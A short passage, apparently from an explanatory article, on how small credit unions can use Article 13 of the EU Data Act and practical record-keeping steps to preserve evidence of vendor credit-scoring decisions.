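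A small credit union may be unable to negotiate any of this because its vendor offers everyone the same contract. Article 13 of the Data Act gives it some protection, since unfair terms on access to data do not bind a business if the other side imposed them unilaterally. The Act presumes a term unfair if it prevents the business from getting a copy of data it provided or generated, during the contract or within a reasonable period afterwards. According to the *FAQ Data Act versione 1.4*, this rule covers contracts concluded after 12 September 2025, and from September 2027 it will also cover some older ones, including those with no end date. Enforcing the rule could still mean a dispute with the only vendor the credit union can afford.

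A credit union can preserve much of the record without the vendor's agreement. Before deciding each application, an officer can save the score, the model version and the details on the screen to the credit union's own storage. Several credit unions could share the cost of a gateway, or ask their trade association to negotiate one set of terms for all of them. If the vendor will not reveal which debt figure it used, the officer can ask the applicant for a recent statement before refusing her and keep a copy that no vendor can erase.
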